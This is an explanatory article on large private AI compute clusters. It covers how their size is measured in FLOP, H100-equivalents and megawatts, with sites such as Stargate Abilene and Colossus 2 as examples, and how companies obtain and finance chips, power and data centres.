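# Large Private AI Compute Clusters and the Governance of Compute

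## What an AI compute cluster is and how its size is measured

An AI compute cluster is a large group of specialised processors, linked by fast networks, that can work together on a single task. These processors, called accelerators or AI chips, carry out huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel, which is most of what an AI model requires. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). "Compute" means the computing power these chips supply. The largest clusters cost tens of billions of dollars each, and a few private companies own or rent them, mainly to build and run systems such as ChatGPT and Claude.

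Governments have taken an interest in AI compute clusters because the hardware is expensive, physically large and countable. Some laws place duties on a developer once it has used more than a set amount of compute to train a model, and export rules restrict the sale of chips above a set performance level. Both kinds of rule depend on measurement, but the available measures do not fully agree, so this section starts with the units.

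*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) uses "cluster" for any amount of compute that works as a single system, even if its parts are far apart. In practice the parts usually sit together in a data centre, because sending data between distant chips takes time. But a data centre is not always one cluster. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, treats nearby buildings (as a rule of thumb, less than 10 km apart) as one data centre if they share an operator or a hardware owner, whether or not a network connects them.

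### One large site

The Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, is a good example. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, Oracle owns the chips, OpenAI uses them, and the site has cost about $31 billion so far. Crusoe, which is building the site, broke ground in June 2024 and planned eight buildings with 4 million square feet of floor space and 1.2 gigawatts (GW) of power (Crusoe, 2025).

Crusoe says each building can run up to 50,000 "GB200 NVL72s" on one network. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that industry sources who write this way usually mean 50,000 single GPUs. The literal reading is impossible here because an NVL72 is a rack of 72 GPUs that draws over 100 kilowatts. Running 50,000 racks would take more than 5 GW, four times the planned supply of the entire site. At 50,000 GPUs per building, the eight buildings would hold about 400,000 chips. That fits Epoch AI's *AI data centers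 updates*, a running log of changes, which lists 302,400 of Nvidia's B300 chips at Abilene on 1 November 2026; the rest are B200s.

The rack is a cabinet a little over 2 metres tall, with a footprint of about half a square metre, and it holds ordinary processors, memory and networking gear as well as the GPUs. It uses 100 kilowatts, compared with about 10 for a rack in a conventional data centre, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Air cannot carry off that much heat. Husch Blackwell, a law firm that advised Crusoe, describes a closed loop of liquid at Abilene that takes heat directly from the chips. Rows of chillers outside the buildings, each with 24 fans, then blow the heat into the air. The site's electricity comes from on-site natural gas and the grid, which includes local wind power.

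The network has at least two levels. NVLink, Nvidia's direct link between neighbouring chips, moves 900 gigabytes per second for each H100, an earlier Nvidia chip that has become the industry's yardstick. That is about seven times the speed of the standard connector inside a server. A slower network connects the servers across the building.

### Training and inference

Training produces a model. The chips process vast amounts of text, images or other data and adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, a little at each step. Inference means running the finished model, as when a user sends a question and the chips compute an answer. Sastry and colleagues point out that training is the most compute-intensive part of developing a model. After release, however, many copies of the same model can run at once.

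Training has favoured many closely connected chips because a large model does not fit on one chip, and the chips training it must keep exchanging data. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes per weight, takes up 2,000 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 25 chips can just hold the weights, with no room for the working data that training also needs. Developers therefore spread each copy of the model over many chips and train many copies in parallel, each on its own portion of the data. After every step, the copies must combine their corrections to the weights before the next step can begin, so one slow link can leave thousands of chips idle.

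Inference has no such step, because each copy of the model fits on a small group of chips and does not need to communicate with the other copies. Distance from the user also doesn't matter much. Epoch AI estimates that a signal takes about 12.5 milliseconds to travel from Texas to New York, while a model needs around 10 seconds to write 1,000 words.

Developers could also split a training run between sites. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) suggests that companies may do so more often as single sites run short of power. Before any gigawatt-scale AI data centre had opened, Epoch AI guessed, without much confidence, that training on one site would remain the norm for about two years. Its reasons were that single sites were growing fast enough and that long-distance networking adds points of failure.

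Training and inference overlap in reinforcement learning, which is part of developing a model but requires the model to produce large numbers of trial answers, a form of inference.

### Counting operations

The basic unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP: one addition or multiplication of numbers with a decimal point. FLOP counts a total, such as all the arithmetic that went into training a model. FLOP/s is a rate, the number of operations a machine can do each second. (Usage is sloppy. Nvidia's "teraFLOPS" means trillions of FLOP/s.)

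A chip's speed depends on how many bits it uses to store each number, because numbers with fewer bits are less exact but quicker to multiply. Nvidia's specification for the standard H100 lists 67 trillion operations per second at 64 bits, 1,979 trillion at 16 bits and 3,958 trillion at 8 bits. The 16-bit and 8-bit figures assume sparsity, a technique in which the chip skips over zeros in the data. According to a footnote in a datasheet from Nvidia (2024), they are half as large without it. To the best of Epoch AI's knowledge, most frontier training runs don't use sparsity. The usable peak of an H100 is therefore about 989 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, or 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP/s, and 1,979 trillion at 8 bits. Because 1,979 trillion is both the 16-bit speed with sparsity and the 8-bit speed without it, it is easy to be wrong by a factor of two.

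To compare clusters with different chips, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI divides a chip's peak 8-bit rate without sparsity by the H100's, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100e, so a million of them equal about 2.3 million H100e.

US export controls use a different yardstick, total processing performance (TPP). It is a chip's peak rate in trillions of operations per second, times the bit length of each operation. For one H100:

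989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

The 8-bit rate gives the same result, since 1,979 × 8 is also about 15,800, because multiplying by the bit length cancels the speed-up from lower precision. TPP describes a single chip, whereas H100e can describe any collection of chips.

H100e and TPP both measure only peak arithmetic performance. The H100 NVL, a variant that Nvidia sells for running language models, has a peak rate about 16% below the standard H100's, so it counts as 0.84 H100e and has a TPP of roughly 13,400. But it has more memory (94 gigabytes against 80) and reads it faster (3.9 terabytes per second against 3.35). Memory speed often limits inference, because the chip has to fetch weights from memory repeatedly as it generates text. Both measures also ignore the connections between chips. A warehouse of 100,000 boxed H100s counts as 100,000 H100e, the same as a finished cluster with that many chips,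 though it can't be used for training.

### Megawatts

Outsiders can often estimate a cluster's power use more easily than its number of chips, but the power figure depends on what it covers. An H100 chip draws up to 700 watts. Once the rest of the server, shared network equipment, cooling and power losses are counted, the whole facility needs roughly twice the rated power of its chips.

Colossus 2, a SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) site in Memphis, Tennessee, shows how power figures for the same cluster can differ. SpaceX's stock-market filing, which Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* draws on, lists the first cluster there as about 110,000 GB200 processors and 210 megawatts (MW). Epoch AI interprets the 210 MW as server power and multiplies it by 1.14 to include other computing equipment. The result is 239 MW of "IT power", the figure it uses to rank sites. To include cooling and other overhead, Epoch AI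 usually multiplies IT power by 1.4, or by 1.2 for hyperscalers, the largest data-centre owners such as Google and Amazon. With the 1.4 factor, the cluster would need about 335 MW in total.

Where no chip count is public, Epoch AI estimates one from satellite images. It counts cooling units and fans, estimates how much heat they can remove, derives the IT power from that, and infers the number of chips from what the owner was buying at the time. Epoch AI estimates that 80% of its power figures fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, which is accurate enough to distinguish a large site from a small one but not to rank sites of similar size. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), dated 6 November, ranked Colossus 2 second with 946 MW. By the end of the month, Epoch AI ranked it first with 1,246 MW.

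Even an exact power figure is a weak guide to compute, because chips differ so much in efficiency. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for four sites in November 2026. The estimate for the site in Inner Mongolia comes from its *Huawei Horinger*. The last column is calculated by division.

| Site | Main chips | IT power (MW) | H100e | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | Nvidia | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 1,180 |
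| New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | Amazon Trainium | 1,037 | 818,000 | 790 |
| Stargate Abilene | Nvidia | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
| Huawei Horinger | Huawei Ascend | 170 | 81,000 | 480 |

New Carlisle has a quarter more power than Abilene but a fifth less compute. A megawatt at Horinger supports well under half as much compute as a megawatt at Abilene. The power figures are also for capacity, and average consumption is typically 60–80% of that because of idle time and maintenance.

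### From chips to training compute

The rules that depend on training need a total, and four numbers produce it:

training compute = chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of the peak rate that goes into useful arithmetic. The rest disappears while chips wait for data from memory, for other chips or for repairs. Take 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision, running for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds), and assume a utilisation of 40%:

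100,000 × 9.9 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 3 × 10^26 FLOP

This cluster performs about 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP a day, so it passes 10^25 FLOP in about three days and 10^26 in about a month. The best-known legal duties begin at these two totals.

The result depends on the assumed utilisation and precision. At 30% utilisation the same 90 days give 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP, and at 50% they give 3.8 × 10^26. Precision matters more. If the developer trains at 8 bits, as Epoch AI believes most frontier developers do, the peak rate doubles, and at the same utilisation the cluster reaches 10^26 FLOP in about two weeks. Because a plain count of operations treats 8-bit and 16-bit multiplications equally, a developer that lowers its precision performs more FLOP in the same hours on the same chips.

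Epoch AI estimates that xAI trained Grok 4 with around 5 × 10^26 FLOP on about 100,000 H100e. At the rate in the example, this would take 146 days at 16 bits or 73 days at 8 bits. Both are believable lengths for a training run, so the rate passes a rough check.

By late 2026, a cluster of 100,000 H100s was no longer remarkable. A single building at Abilene has about 127,000 H100e. The whole site could perform 10^26 FLOP in about three days at 16-bit precision if every chip worked on one training run. That assumption is doubtful, because operators can divide a site among users or run many jobs in parallel. The size of a data centre therefore sets an upper limit on the size of a training run, and the actual run may be smaller.

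### Growth since 2019

The peak 16-bit performance of the leading AI supercomputers grew about 2.5-fold a year between 2019 and early 2025, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. At that rate, performance grows more than 200-fold in six years. Power needs doubled each year. In March 2025 the largest system was xAI's first Colossus, which used about 300 MW and had hardware costing an estimated $7 billion.

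Growth has been faster since then. OpenAI probably trained GPT-4, released in March 2023, on 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips, equal to about 7,600 H100s at 16 bits. According to Epoch AI, the largest site had 100,000 H100e in September 2024, 300,000 in June 2025 and 760,000 in May 2026. By the end of November, Colossus 2 had 1,475,000, nearly double the May record. Epoch AI estimates that the compute record has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The two growth rates are not exactly comparable, because the older study counts 16-bit operations and Epoch AI counts 8-bit ones.

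Power has risen more slowly than compute because each generation of chips does more arithmetic per watt. Even so, the record power for a single site has doubled about every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. This is faster than the earlier trend of doubling every year, which would have taken the largest site from 300 MW in March 2025 to about 950 MW by November 2026, roughly 300 MW less than Epoch AI's estimate for Colossus 2.

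## How companies obtain chips, sites, power and money

A company that wants an AI cluster needs chips, a building, electricity and the money to pay for them. These come from different industries with different waiting times. Chips sit idle if they arrive before the power supply, and a finished building earns nothing until it has chips, so much of the work is getting everything to arrive together. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and SpaceX do most of this work themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent clusters from companies that have already built them.

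### From lithography machine to server rack

The supply chain begins with lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon wafers. The most advanced chips require machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. TSMC (Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company) buys these machines and manufactures chips that other companies design, including Nvidia's and AMD's GPUs. Google designs its TPUs with Broadcom, and Amazon's chip unit, Annapurna Labs, designs its Trainium chips.

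An accelerator combines a processor with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory chips and placed right beside the processor. The three makers of HBM are SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. TSMC joins the processor and memory in a single package using a process called CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate). Both sit on an interposer, a thin piece of silicon with much finer wiring than a circuit board's. Nvidia's Blackwell package combines two large processor dies with eight memory stacks, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*. Server manufacturers build the tested packages into boards and racks. Nvidia sells a significant share of its hardware through these manufacturers, so its direct customer is often not the company that will own the cluster.

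In 2026 TSMC's most advanced production lines and its packaging lines limited the supply of AI chips. In July TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, called packaging capacity "extremely tight" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain* (Chen, 2026) traced the shortages at Nvidia and other chip designers to the same two stages. Some of the unmet demand went to other manufacturers and to firms that assemble and test chips.

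TSMC cannot expand quickly, because it has to wait for equipment. Delivery times, previously three to six months, have reportedly grown to as much as eight. Tom's Hardware reports that TSMC placed this year's equipment orders at existing prices instead of bargaining for discounts as it usually does. A Blackwell chip also reportedly takes three to four times as long to test as its predecessor, Hopper, and the next generation, Rubin, could take up to seven times as long. TSMC and its partners therefore need more test equipment to ship the same number of chips.

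Published estimates of packaging capacity differ. Tom's Hardware cites industry estimates of more than 106,000 wafers a month in 2026 and a target of 227,000 in 2027. Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia, Chipmakers Face Higher Costs?*, citing Taiwan's China Times, gives figures of more than 130,000 and 200,000. Capacity more than doubles in a year under the first set of figures but grows by about half under the second, so forecasts of the number of accelerators in 2027 depend on which set is used. GlobalFoundries, a new American source of interposers, expects to increase production only in the first half of 2028, too late to help in 2027.

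Memory is also scarce enough to affect budgets. Amazon cited rising memory costs when it raised its planned spending for 2026 from $200 billion to $220 billion, according to EMARKETER's *Big Tech's AI spending spree lives or dies on enterprise demand*. At least part of the extra $20 billion therefore pays for more expensive parts rather than more computing power.

### Who gets the scarce chips

TSMC divides its production among chip designers before any cloud company receives chips. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) cites supply-chain sources who say Nvidia and Apple receive most of the advanced capacity. Amazon's Annapurna gained a larger share of the advanced 3-nanometre line after Amazon sent TSMC more AI chip designs to produce.

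Price has some influence on who gets supply. TSMC is reportedly considering increases of up to 20% for packaging and 5–10% for advanced wafers in 2027. Customers who want more than their original allocation may have to pay extra, which could raise some of their costs by up to 25%. These increases are modest for a product in such short supply, so a customer's existing allocation probably still matters more than its willingness to pay.

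Nvidia then allocates its own chips. It has said that large cloud companies account for about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI used such statements, analysts' figures and company spending to estimate that Microsoft accounted for about 21% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025, Meta 13%, Amazon and Google 9% each, and Oracle 7–8%. Nvidia has not published this breakdown, and the estimate for Oracle is the least certain.

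Large buyers order early and in bulk. By August 2024 Google had ordered 400,000 Nvidia GB200s, worth about $15 billion. By January 2025 Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta had each placed orders of at least $10 billion for Blackwell racks. Large buyers also pay less per chip than the average customer. Smaller buyers still obtain chips, however. In the quarter ending January 2026, Nvidia's sales to other customers grew faster than its sales to the five largest, whose share fell to slightly over half.

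An order doesn't guarantee a working cluster on schedule. Customers cancelled or delayed some early Blackwell orders because the racks overheated. Installation also takes time. CoreWeave, a neocloud (a company whose main business is renting out AI chips), said in May 2025 that it took about three months to start earning money from hardware after receiving it. By the end of that year it had cut the wait to weeks.

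### Buying, designing and renting

A company that buys its chips decides what runs on them and can rent out any it doesn't need, but it bears the loss if the chips become obsolete. In the third quarter of 2026, about 65% of Google's spending on technical infrastructure went to servers and networking equipment, which it expects to use for six years. The rest went to data centres, which have useful lives of 7 to 40 years.

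A company that designs its own chips avoids paying Nvidia's profit margin, and competitors cannot simply outbid it for those chips. But it still has to wait for manufacturing capacity at TSMC. Epoch AI estimates that Google spent about $12–13 billion on its own chips, called TPUs, in 2025. Google still bought Nvidia chips in large numbers. Nvidia's chips remain the most popular with cloud customers, and one industry analyst says Google had to buy them because it was short of TPUs. Google has also begun to sell TPU systems to other companies.

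Renting compute lets an AI developer grow without first raising all the money needed to build a data centre. OpenAI's rented capacity rose from 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 to 0.6 GW in 2024 and 1.9 GW in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Media reports put its cloud bill for 2025 at $16 billion. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026.

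A cloud company that rents out computing capacity may itself rent the buildings that house it. Oracle has grown its cloud business quickly by using other companies' data-centre buildings (S&P Global, 2025), and has said that the "vast majority" of its capital spending goes on computing equipment rather than land and buildings. One example is Abilene, where Crusoe is building the site.

Companies that rent chips are exposed to changes in market prices, and the price of an hour on a GPU rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026. To secure supply, developers sign contracts for capacity that often does not yet exist. In April 2026 Anthropic agreed multi-gigawatt expansions with Amazon and Google, its two main suppliers, and added CoreWeave as a third. Amazon aims to bring 1 GW of Trainium chips online for Anthropic within the year. OpenAI, which started with Microsoft, signed with Google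 in 2025 and with Amazon in February 2026. These contracts give the developer a place in the queue and the provider expected income that it can show to lenders.

A multi-year contract can commit the buyer to only a few months of payments. Futurum Group's *SpaceX S-1*, an analysis of SpaceX's stock-market filing, reports that Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, which would total $45 billion over three years. But either side can end the agreement with 90 days' notice, according to the news site SpaceWar, so Anthropic is committed to about $3.75 billion at any given time.

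Rents in 2026 were high enough to change SpaceX's business. In June, Google agreed to pay it $920 million a month, starting in October, for about 110,000 Nvidia GPUs and related hardware, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX closes $40 billion debt financing for GPUs*. That is about $8,400 per GPU each month, or $11.50 an hour. Hargreaves Lansdown's *SpaceX (Q3 Results)*, a broker's note, puts the cost of building 1 GW at $30–50 billion. If Google's GPUs need as much power as the first 110,000 at Colossus 2, about 335 MW, the cluster would cost $10–17 billion to build. Google's rent of $11 billion a year would cover that in roughly 11 to 18 months, before running costs.

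SpaceX's AI business had revenue of $7.6 billion in the third quarter, mostly from renting out computing capacity, according to *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges* (Sriram, 2026). Its customers include Anthropic, Google and Reflection AI, which all make models that compete with SpaceX's Grok.

### Paying for the build-out

Capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on long-lived assets such as servers and buildings. The table shows the four largest spenders' planned capex for 2026, in billions of dollars, as compiled in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026).

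| Company | Plan in January | Plan in July | Plan in October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Google | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | 140+ (estimate) | 175 | 170 |
| Total | 640+ | 720–745 | 720–740 |

The companies' spending plans had reached about $725 billion after the first-quarter results, according to Tom's Hardware. Amazon and Google later raised theirs. Microsoft cut its plan by $5 billion in October because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity. Some of the money is for things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses.

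Fitzgerald puts third-quarter spending at $210 billion. The Financial Times puts it at $207 billion, according to *Техногіганти втратили $900 млрд капіталізації через ШІ*, Finance.ua's Ukrainian summary of its report. The gap matches the difference between their figures for Amazon. Fitzgerald's Amazon figure includes equipment acquired through finance leases.

Until recently these companies could pay for their data centres out of current income. In the third quarter of 2025 Amazon, Google and Meta together had $36.4 billion left after operating costs and capital expenditure (their free cash flow). A year later the figure was minus $45.2 billion. Microsoft was the exception, with free cash flow of $18.6 billion.

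Bonds have filled part of the gap. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued $218 billion of investment-grade bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. Rating agencies consider default on such bonds unlikely. Buyers are lending to the whole company, so if AI earns less than expected, Amazon can still repay them from its retail business and Alphabet from Google's advertising.

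A company can also have someone else own the data centre. A special-purpose company raises money from outside investors, buys or builds the assets and leases them to the firm that will use them. Meta's projects in Louisiana and Texas have a similar structure. Meta holds 20% and has committed to pay that share of an expected $41 billion, or about $8 billion, while others provide the remaining $33 billion. Meta will pay rent from 2028 in Texas and from 2029 in Louisiana.

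Deals of this kind spread the cost over many years, so capex does not include everything a company has promised to spend. By mid-2026 Meta had $279 billion in future data-centre leases, up from $183 billion a quarter earlier. At the end of September Google had $924 billion in future purchase commitments and another $152 billion in other obligations and leases that had not started. Google's two sums together equal more than five years of its capex at the 2026 rate.

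Smaller companies have less income from other businesses to support a loan, so they pledge their GPUs as collateral, usually along with the contracts under which customers rent them. If the borrower fails to pay, the lender can take the GPUs and sell them or rent them out. CoreWeave raised $2.3 billion through a chip-backed loan of this kind in 2023. The lender's main risk is that the collateral loses value quickly. Each new generation of chips does more work per watt, which lowers the price of older ones, and a wave of defaults would put many used GPUs on the market at the same time. Lenders therefore look closely at who has signed the rental contracts and for how long.

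SpaceX's $40 billion of debt for GPUs shows the difference that other income makes. The proposal that emerged in October 2026 consisted of $10 billion in bank loans and $30 billion in investment-grade debt. SpaceX estimated that this could pay for about 360,000 Rubin GPUs in 5,000 racks, or roughly $111,000 per GPU with its share of the rack. Elon Musk said that the company had closed the deal because of its investment-grade status and its revenue from Starlink and the space business. (It is unclear whether "closed" meant that investors had agreed to the final price.)

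Chip suppliers have also become a source of money. Meta announced plans to issue $95 billion of securities with the backing of Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, which all sell chips or chip designs to large AI companies, according to Finance.ua. Amazon and Google own shares in Anthropic and rent it much of its computing power.

### The argument over circular finance

Critics of these arrangements worry that the industry is partly buying from itself. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which spends it all on the chipmaker's products. The chipmaker can report $10 billion in sales, but it has in effect exchanged chips for a stake in its customer, and nobody outside the two companies has paid for anything yet. The investment will have been sensible if the developer later earns enough from its own customers, but otherwise the sales will stop and the stake will lose value at the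 same time.

Rental contracts can have a similar effect without any investment. Google rents GPUs from SpaceX and rents out its own chips to Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic also rents from SpaceX. One developer's demand can therefore appear in the growth figures of several companies, and a drop in that demand would affect all of them. At its full rate, Anthropic's contract brings SpaceX $3.75 billion a quarter, about half of what SpaceX's AI business earned in the third quarter.

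Spending may also grow faster than companies' ability to pay for it. Bank of America estimates that the largest data-centre owners could spend $1,163 billion in 2027 and end the year with negative cash flow of about $163 billion. Investors have already reacted. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% in a day after its October results, even though its cloud revenue had more than doubled (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*).

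Neoclouds would suffer first if lending largely stopped. Musk claimed in October that debt markets had largely closed to companies without substantial revenue from businesses other than AI data centres, and he predicted that few of the more than 200 neoclouds would survive. He has an interest in saying so because SpaceX competes with them, but he was replying to a similar warning from the investor Chamath Palihapitiya, who had said that financing pressure and construction delays could leave computing capacity idle in 2027.

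The main reply is that customers keep buying. Microsoft's cloud business, Azure, grew by 48% in the third quarter and Amazon's grew by 39%. Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said that demand still exceeded supply. Google's cloud customers had signed contracts for $155 billion of future services by the autumn of 2025 and for $460 billion by the following spring. Rising GPU rents also suggest strong demand, since a glut would have pushed them down.

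Cloud companies' revenue and their contracts for future services both include money from AI developers, so neither is enough to tell whether the same money is circulating between the two groups. Anthropic's own revenue is a better test because it comes from the people and companies that use Claude. Its annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and was reportedly approaching $45 billion by May. Its spending on compute was expected to reach about $6 billion in the second quarter, or $24 billion a year. On these figures, Anthropic's customers were paying well over the cost of its compute, though it had other expenses and much larger contracts ahead.

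It also matters who Anthropic's customers are. The analyst Craig Moffett argues that the build-out needs customers from outside the technology sector, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026). A start-up that pays for Claude with investors' money may disappear in the same downturn that hurts AI developers. SpaceX's quarterly filing does not break down its customers by industry or give its revenue from outside technology. Without such figures from SpaceX and other providers, it is hard to know how much demand would survive a fall in AI investment.

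### Grid connections, turbines and permits

A data centre normally gets its electricity from the grid. The developer applies to the local utility, which studies whether its power stations and lines can handle the extra load and then often has to build new lines or substations. The process can take years, whereas SpaceX has put up data-centre buildings in four or five months.

Many developers have responded by generating power on site, usually from natural gas. The industry calls this "behind the meter", because the electricity never passes through the utility's meter. Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2026), in *Elon Is Doing It Again*, write that in 2025 critics dismissed on-site gas as a science experiment. Their research firm, SemiAnalysis, expects more than 40 GW of data centre capacity to use behind-the-meter power by 2028.

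Generating power on site avoids the wait for a grid connection but creates other problems. Gas turbines pollute the air, so they need permits, which may limit how much they can run. A site with 2 GW of turbines therefore may not have 2 GW of power all year round. Neighbours may also object to the noise. The site must also handle sharp swings in its own power use, which can occur because the chips in a large training run all pause together to exchange results. Batteries absorb some of these swings.

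Cooling, access to water and local opposition can also hold up a finished building, and local opposition has led some places to halt new projects. SpaceX often starts building before it has settled where the power will come from. SemiAnalysis counted more than 9 GW of data-centre capacity on the way at SpaceX's sites in November 2026, but only a little over 8 GW of power supply.

### Colossus 2 from start to present

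Colossus 2 shows how a company combines these resources. xAI, then independent and now part of SpaceX, bought a warehouse in Memphis for the project in March 2025. The site is close to the Mississippi border, and much of its power comes from Mississippi.

SemiAnalysis estimates from observations of the site that xAI added the first cluster, with 210 MW of server power, in 91 days. xAI used truck-mounted gas turbines so that it did not have to wait for a full grid connection.

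Independent figures suggest that most of this cluster was running by the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 1 and 2 then had about 550,000 H100e, of which about 300,000 were in Colossus 1 and 250,000 in Colossus 2. The 110,000 GB200s in Colossus 2's first cluster would supply 275,000 if all were running, at roughly 2.5 H100e per chip.

The site grew quickly in 2026. Musk said that two of its buildings, Macrohard and Macroharder, had 550,000 GPUs in operation on 25 September. Barrientos notes in *Elon Musk Says SpaceX Will Build More AI Computing Power* that nobody has verified this independently. At 2.5 H100e each, those GPUs would amount to about 1.4 million H100e. Epoch AI's ranking of early November gave Colossus 2 only 946 MW, enough to power about 1.1 million H100e. SpaceX may have installed chips that it could not yet power, or the ranking may have lagged behind construction.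 By the end of November, Epoch AI's estimate had passed Musk's figure.

SpaceX has since added another building in Memphis, MiniHard, in about five months. It has also bought Gun Range, a plot just over the Mississippi border, where SemiAnalysis expects construction to take about four months.

SpaceX spent $12.7 billion on AI data centres and chips across all its sites in 2025, $7.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $16.4 billion in the third. It also leases computing equipment from Valor, an investment firm, for about $20.2 billion in total. Antonio Gracias runs Valor and sits on SpaceX's board, so he has an interest on both sides of the deal. SpaceX raised more money through its stock-market listing in June 2026. Its $40 billion of new debt is for chips it expects in the first half of 2027.

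SpaceX rents all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic, a competitor, and uses another part of Colossus 2 for its own AI models. Both clusters were originally meant for training Grok. By the autumn of 2026, Anthropic's payments were helping to fund the expansion.

Power is the least settled part of the project. TechRadar's *SpaceX säger sig kunna bygga mer datorkapacitet än Google* reports that on-site generating capacity was 0.4 GW in January 2026 and that SemiAnalysis expected it to reach about 2.4 GW by December. The site's 89 gas turbines have a combined capacity of about 2.5 GW, but emissions limits will hold their long-term output to about 1.24 GW. Mississippi has reportedly allowed SpaceX to run additional turbines on condition that it phases them out by July 2027.

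Colossus 2 may already need more power than the long-term limit allows. Epoch AI's end-of-November estimate of 1,246 MW for the computing equipment alone implies about 1.7 GW for the whole site, including cooling and other overhead. When the temporary permit ends, SpaceX would have to find about 500 MW elsewhere to run the site at full load, even if it added no more chips.

SpaceX plans to get about 1.2 GW from the grid. Together with the permitted turbines, this would make 2.44 GW, which SemiAnalysis believes is still about 300 MW short of what the expanded site will need. SpaceX has installed or ordered 1,377 Tesla Megapack batteries with a total capacity of about 5.9 gigawatt-hours. They could cover a 300 MW gap for nearly 20 hours before they had to recharge. If demand exceeds supply all day, they cannot recharge, and SpaceX will have to run fewer chips or buy more power.

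## Who owns the chips and who uses them

Companies often train AI models on clusters they don't own. SpaceX, for example, owns Colossus 2 but rents part of it to Anthropic. Five companies own most of the world's AI compute, while OpenAI and Anthropic, two of its largest users, own almost none.

### The largest owners

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, Epoch AI estimates. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100e by then, so the five companies owned roughly 14 million. Google alone owned around 5 million, a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Its own TPUs provided almost 4 million of that, while the other four companies relied mostly on Nvidia chips. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world total, not counting smuggled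 chips or capacity they rented abroad.

SpaceX's Memphis clusters made up about 3% of the total, which leaves roughly a fifth. Epoch AI's *FAQ* does not fully break down this remainder but says neoclouds are probably the largest group in it. CoreWeave, the biggest, had 850 MW of active data-centre capacity, and there are at least dozens of other neoclouds. Some businesses and scientific institutions, such as the US national laboratories, also buy chips for their own use.

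These shares describe the end of 2025, and the industry has added a lot of computing power since. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped TPUs totaling 2 million H100e, half the TPU computing power Google had at the end of 2025. Google's share hasn't necessarily risen, because Google now sells some TPU systems to other companies.

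### How Epoch AI estimates ownership

Chipmakers don't publish lists of their customers' purchases, so Epoch AI uses each maker's revenue and average prices to estimate how many chips the maker has sold, then divides them among buyers. When a cloud company designs chips for itself, Epoch AI assigns all of them to that company. It also assigns all of Huawei's chips to China, because it has seen no sign of large sales elsewhere.

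Ownership of Nvidia's chips is harder to estimate because Nvidia has many customers. Epoch AI estimates each hyperscaler's share of Nvidia's revenue using figures from analysts such as the research firm Omdia, which estimated that Microsoft bought 485,000 chips in 2024, Meta 224,000 and Oracle 125,000. Epoch AI then checks the shares against each company's capital spending. Based on analysts' figures, Meta accounted for about 11% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2024. If that share had stayed the same in 2025, Nvidia chips would have made up a shrinking part of Meta's budget while Meta was expanding its AI work, so Epoch AI raised its estimate for 2025 to about 13%.

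To show the uncertainty, Epoch AI runs its model many times with different plausible inputs, then reports the median and the range that contains 90% of the results. For Google's TPUs, the range is 3.1 to 4.5 million H100e. Two companies' ranges can overlap even when it is fairly certain which company has more computing power, because some errors affect both estimates. For example, if Epoch AI has overestimated Nvidia's total sales, its figures for Microsoft and Meta are both too high.

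The total is uncertain as well, since a sold chip may not be running yet. Nvidia records a sale when it delivers to its direct customer, which is often a server manufacturer. About 16 million H100e were running at the end of 2025 if chips take three months to go from sale to operation, or 12 million if they take six. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world's capacity at 17.1 million.

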